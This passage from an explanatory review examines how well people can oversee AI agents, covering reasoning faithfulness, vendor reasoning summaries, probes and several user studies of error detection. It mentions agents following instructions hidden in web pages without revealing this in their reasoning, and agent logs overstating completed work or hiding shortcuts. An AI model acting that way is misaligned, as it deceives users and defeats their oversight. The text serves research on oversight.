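The same mechanism should apply to agents, because they run on the same kind of model and produce reasoning in the same way. A long run includes both easy and hard decisions. Planning how to move a company's payroll to a new system takes many written steps, and METR's results suggest that the written reasoning would contain most of them. Following an instruction hidden in a web page takes no more reasoning than copying a professor's answer, so the written reasoning could easily leave out the instruction.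 The explanation may be weakest, then, in the case where Shavit and colleagues wanted users to see everything the agent read.

The log gives agents one advantage over these experiments. If an agent writes that it undid a change because the tests failed, the log can at least show whether they failed.

### What developers let users see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer deployers summaries of their current models' reasoning rather than the chain of thought that Shavit and colleagues wanted users to see.

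According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, its guide for developers as of late November 2026, no setting returns the raw reasoning. A deployer can request a summary, which a different model writes. Recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default. A newer option returns only the short progress updates that some models write between tool calls, such as a note that the agent has found a bug and is about to edit a file. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse, and that it lets deployers omit the summary mainly so that the answer starts to appear sooner. A recent model may refuse if a user asks it to write out its internal reasoning in the answer.

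Anthropic used to share Claude's reasoning more openly. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while customers using Claude 4 models had to ask their account team for it.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from mid-2026, likewise rules out access to the raw reasoning, without explaining why. As with Codex, deployers can receive it only in encrypted form, with a summary if they opt in. Vercel, which provides access to many developers' models, also documents the summary option in a guide that uses GPT-6 Astra as its example. Summaries have not always been dependable for agents. A reply in an OpenAI forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, said that o3 sometimes left them out, particularly when the request included tools.

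Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which each reasoning step comes with an encrypted record and an optional summary. Google warns that the summary may be empty.

Deployers that run an open-weight model themselves can display its raw reasoning, which is also why researchers often test such models. Young's faithfulness rates and the readability scores from Emmons and colleagues were both measured on raw reasoning rather than summaries. A summary could omit the only sentence mentioning a hint, and the user would have no original to compare it with.

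### Probes as an alternative

Shavit and colleagues also suggested showing users data from probes, which would avoid relying on the model's own words. Researchers train each probe to predict something specific, such as which option the model will choose. Probes have since become useful in research, as the *Reasoning Theater* experiments show, but they have not become a display for users. Anthropic's settings offer a summary, progress updates or nothing, and OpenAI's offer summaries with different levels of detail. Deployers of these models receive text and encrypted reasoning rather than the internal activity that a probe reads, so they can't easily add their own probes.

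Probes can also be less accurate than they first appear. Jia and Mu trained one to predict whether a model would ignore an altered step, correct it or follow it. It appeared to be 99.9% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 75.0% after they fixed errors in its training labels. A related probe, which predicted only whether the model would ignore the step, matched human labels 66.7% of the time. Always guessing "ignore" would have matched them 60.6% of the time.

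Even an accurate probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect. In the cheesecake errand, a probe might show that the agent had chosen the flight before it wrote any explanation. It would not show that the idea came from a recipe page, unless someone had trained a probe to detect that.

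## Whether users can find mistakes from these records

A complete log and a faithful explanation help only if the user can find the agent's mistakes in them. The user has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, and judge whether it matters. In the cheesecake errand, the payment to an airline is easy to notice and obviously matters, but finding the recipe page that led to it takes longer. If the agent had instead bought a different brand of cream cheese, only the user could say whether that was a mistake.

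A record has to be detailed to show a small error, such as a wrong date on a booking form, but more detail means the user has to read more to find the error. A summary such as "Found two museum tickets and added them to the cart" is quick to read but leaves out the date. Completion reports are an extreme case of leaving out detail, since they mention about one action in eleven.

### Three studies of one web agent

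*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines this conflict in three studies of Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research. Its interface shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

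In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

The one failed pizza order shows how a record can mislead a user who reads it. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant needed to compare the log with the cart to find the mistake, since the log alone didn't show it.

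In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Participants also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One saw that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

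#### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in prose, with links from key phrases to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside those the agent had met. For a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the agent searched only Friday trains. The specification then listed the assumptions behind the answer, which for a museum membership might include that the family would bring no guests.

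Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct. The full Magentic-UI trace was always available too.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. Each display was tested with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap. There were 23 judgements of wrong answers per display, so the percentages represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements.

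Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent that opens the museum's website, finds the price page and adds up the tickets has taken sensible steps, even if it read the price from the wrong row. A flowchart shows those steps clearly but can hide the misread price. However, participants also struggled when they couldn't see the steps, and they turned to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other displays.

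#### A better interface, tested

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and a version of the original for the other four.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

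g = small-sample correction × (average with new interface − average with original) ÷ standard deviation

When participants correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the original interface and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation, which measures how much the times varied, was about 62 seconds, so the difference of −41 seconds is about −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

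| Measure | Original | New | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when participants accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and with 12 participants these ranges are wide. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study does not rule out an effect on accuracy. The interval for speed includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. A study this small can uncover problems, such as the misplaced trust in the cart's log, but it cannot establish how much a new display helps.

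The new interface helped participants find errors sooner, but they did not find more of them. The averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the original interface.

The rise in confidence is more worrying, because users who feel sure of a wrong answer have less reason to check it again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to this rise. The interface ticked any requirement that the agent reported as met in its trace, even when the agent was wrong.

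### Faster reading and better understanding

Other researchers report larger gains from better displays, but mostly on easier tasks than noticing an error unprompted. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and timings. Eight people answered questions about finished runs using this dashboard and an existing one. With the new dashboard, they were 59 seconds faster on questions about how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds faster on questions about the files it had produced. The quiz questions specified where to find the relevant information, so they measured how quickly people could look it up.

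*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether users can find errors. Its system, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram with failed actions in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. They did much better with the diagram than with ordinary text logs. But participants who were asked where the error was already knew there was one. Red marks also help only with actions that fail, so the purchase of an unwanted plane ticket would look like a success.

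In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) involved users while the agent was still working. In a first study with eight people, three wanted to ask follow-up questions about the agent's steps because the written explanations did not tell them enough. The researchers then built Pista, an agent that pauses after each important change to a spreadsheet, explains it, shows the formula, and lets the user ask a question or correct that step. The agent's answers could still be confabulations, but the user can check the formula.

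Sixteen people compared Pista with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Participants explained the agent's work in more depth after using Pista. They also found slightly more problems, but Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, and the count includes problems that the tool pointed out. Participants completed about half of the required subtasks with either version. One said that trusting Pista more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

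| Study | People | Speed | Comprehension | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | 41 seconds faster when they recognised a wrong answer | Not measured | 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 90 seconds per question, against 145 | 93% of questions correct, against 80% | Not measured |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | 44 seconds per question, against 100 | 95% of questions correct, against 76% | Only in answer to set questions |
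| Sabouri and colleagues | 16 | Not measured | 4.38 points of explanation, against 2.94 | 2.12 problems per session, against 1.75 |

The largest of these comparisons tested whole strategies for supervising an agent rather than a single display. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how users delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. The strategy affected whether users encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they could correct one once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users did not become correspondingly better at stepping in. It may therefore be easier to prevent some mistakes than to help users catch them.

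### Mistakes without a warning

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how people miss errors. Its 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent, so the study tested how they reviewed the agent's work rather than how they read a log.

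Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks, so inattention does not explain most of the misses. But the checks were often too general to expose the defect.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the problem, because the balance should then be zero. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not. Across all the tasks, there were 35 cases in which participants produced evidence that could expose a defect. In five of those cases, they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

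Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents was not linked to success, so people who delegate a lot of work to agents may be no better at checking it.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its check. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The drop fits a familiar problem with automation, where people monitor a system less closely when it usually works.

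### Oversight in ordinary use

Participants in an experiment know they are supposed to check the agent, but people at work decide for themselves how much checking is worthwhile. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Reading a trace is mainly part of the last two. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary of the interviews, the developers used spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews.

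Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users, most of whom also reviewed an agent's work only after it had finished. Some watched intermediate steps when a task was risky or ambiguous. The users doubted summaries written by the agent and preferred evidence of what it had done. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular users of AI, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked. These users said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had done well before.

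Users can miss an agent's actions even when they watch it live. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of how agents and their users respond to manipulative websites, participants saw the agent's written plan beside its actions in the browser. Eight said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

Even specialists can find it hard to judge an agent's work when they set out to examine it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's team gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex routine research tasks, then examines the outputs, traces and logs. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

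In science, other researchers need to know that a plausible result came from a sound method. An agent may improvise a step that does not appear in the final result, and only someone who knows the field can judge whether that step was acceptable. Passi and Singh argue that to oversee a system effectively, people must understand it, see what it does, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. A trace provides only part of this. They want employers to give reviewers enough time, training and authority, since otherwise reviewers can be blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The fieldwork explains how oversight breaks down but does not measure how often.

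### Flagging the actions that matter

If users will read only part of a record, one remedy is to point them to the most important part. Shavit and colleagues asked in 2023 how users could pick out the actions most likely to be mistaken. The system could flag consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people. In the cheesecake errand, a flag on the airline payment would have been enough for the user to find the mistake.

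Flagging actions by their consequences would have helped participants in the Magentic-UI studies less. Their agents made mistakes such as estimating a price, failing to scroll down a page or leaving a residency box unticked. None of these actions is irreversible or looks dangerous, yet each could change the answer. Magentic-UI already asks for approval before irreversible actions, and most of the aquarium calculations were still wrong. Such flags can protect users from harm, but they don't show whether the work is correct. Flagging assumptions would address more of these errors. The specification display flagged them, but users of the final version still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers.

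Too many flags would recreate the original problem of having too much to review. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, two of which need attention, and a flagging system catches both but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The user sees about 12 flags instead of 200 actions, which is manageable. With 20 such runs a day, the user sees about 240 flags, about 200 of them false alarms. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending too many decisions to a tired reviewer can make an agent less safe, and that a flagging system must limit them, partly because an attacker could flood the reviewer. It also rejects the assumption that there is one correct answer about which actions are risky. A command to delete test folders could alarm an accountant but not a developer who runs it all day.

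The evidence that flags help is indirect. Chen and colleagues found that users' interventions depended partly on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgement. Pista's pauses work somewhat like flags, because Pista stops only for changes to data or formulas and for decisions that affect later steps. But it combines the pauses with explanations, editing and suggested questions, so the experiment cannot show what the pauses contributed.

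A direct test would give people the same runs with and without flags and count how many harmful actions they caught. It would also need to include harmful actions that the system failed to flag, since users might stop checking actions that aren't flagged. None of the experiments on Magentic-UI, AgentGUI, VibeTrace or Pista did this.
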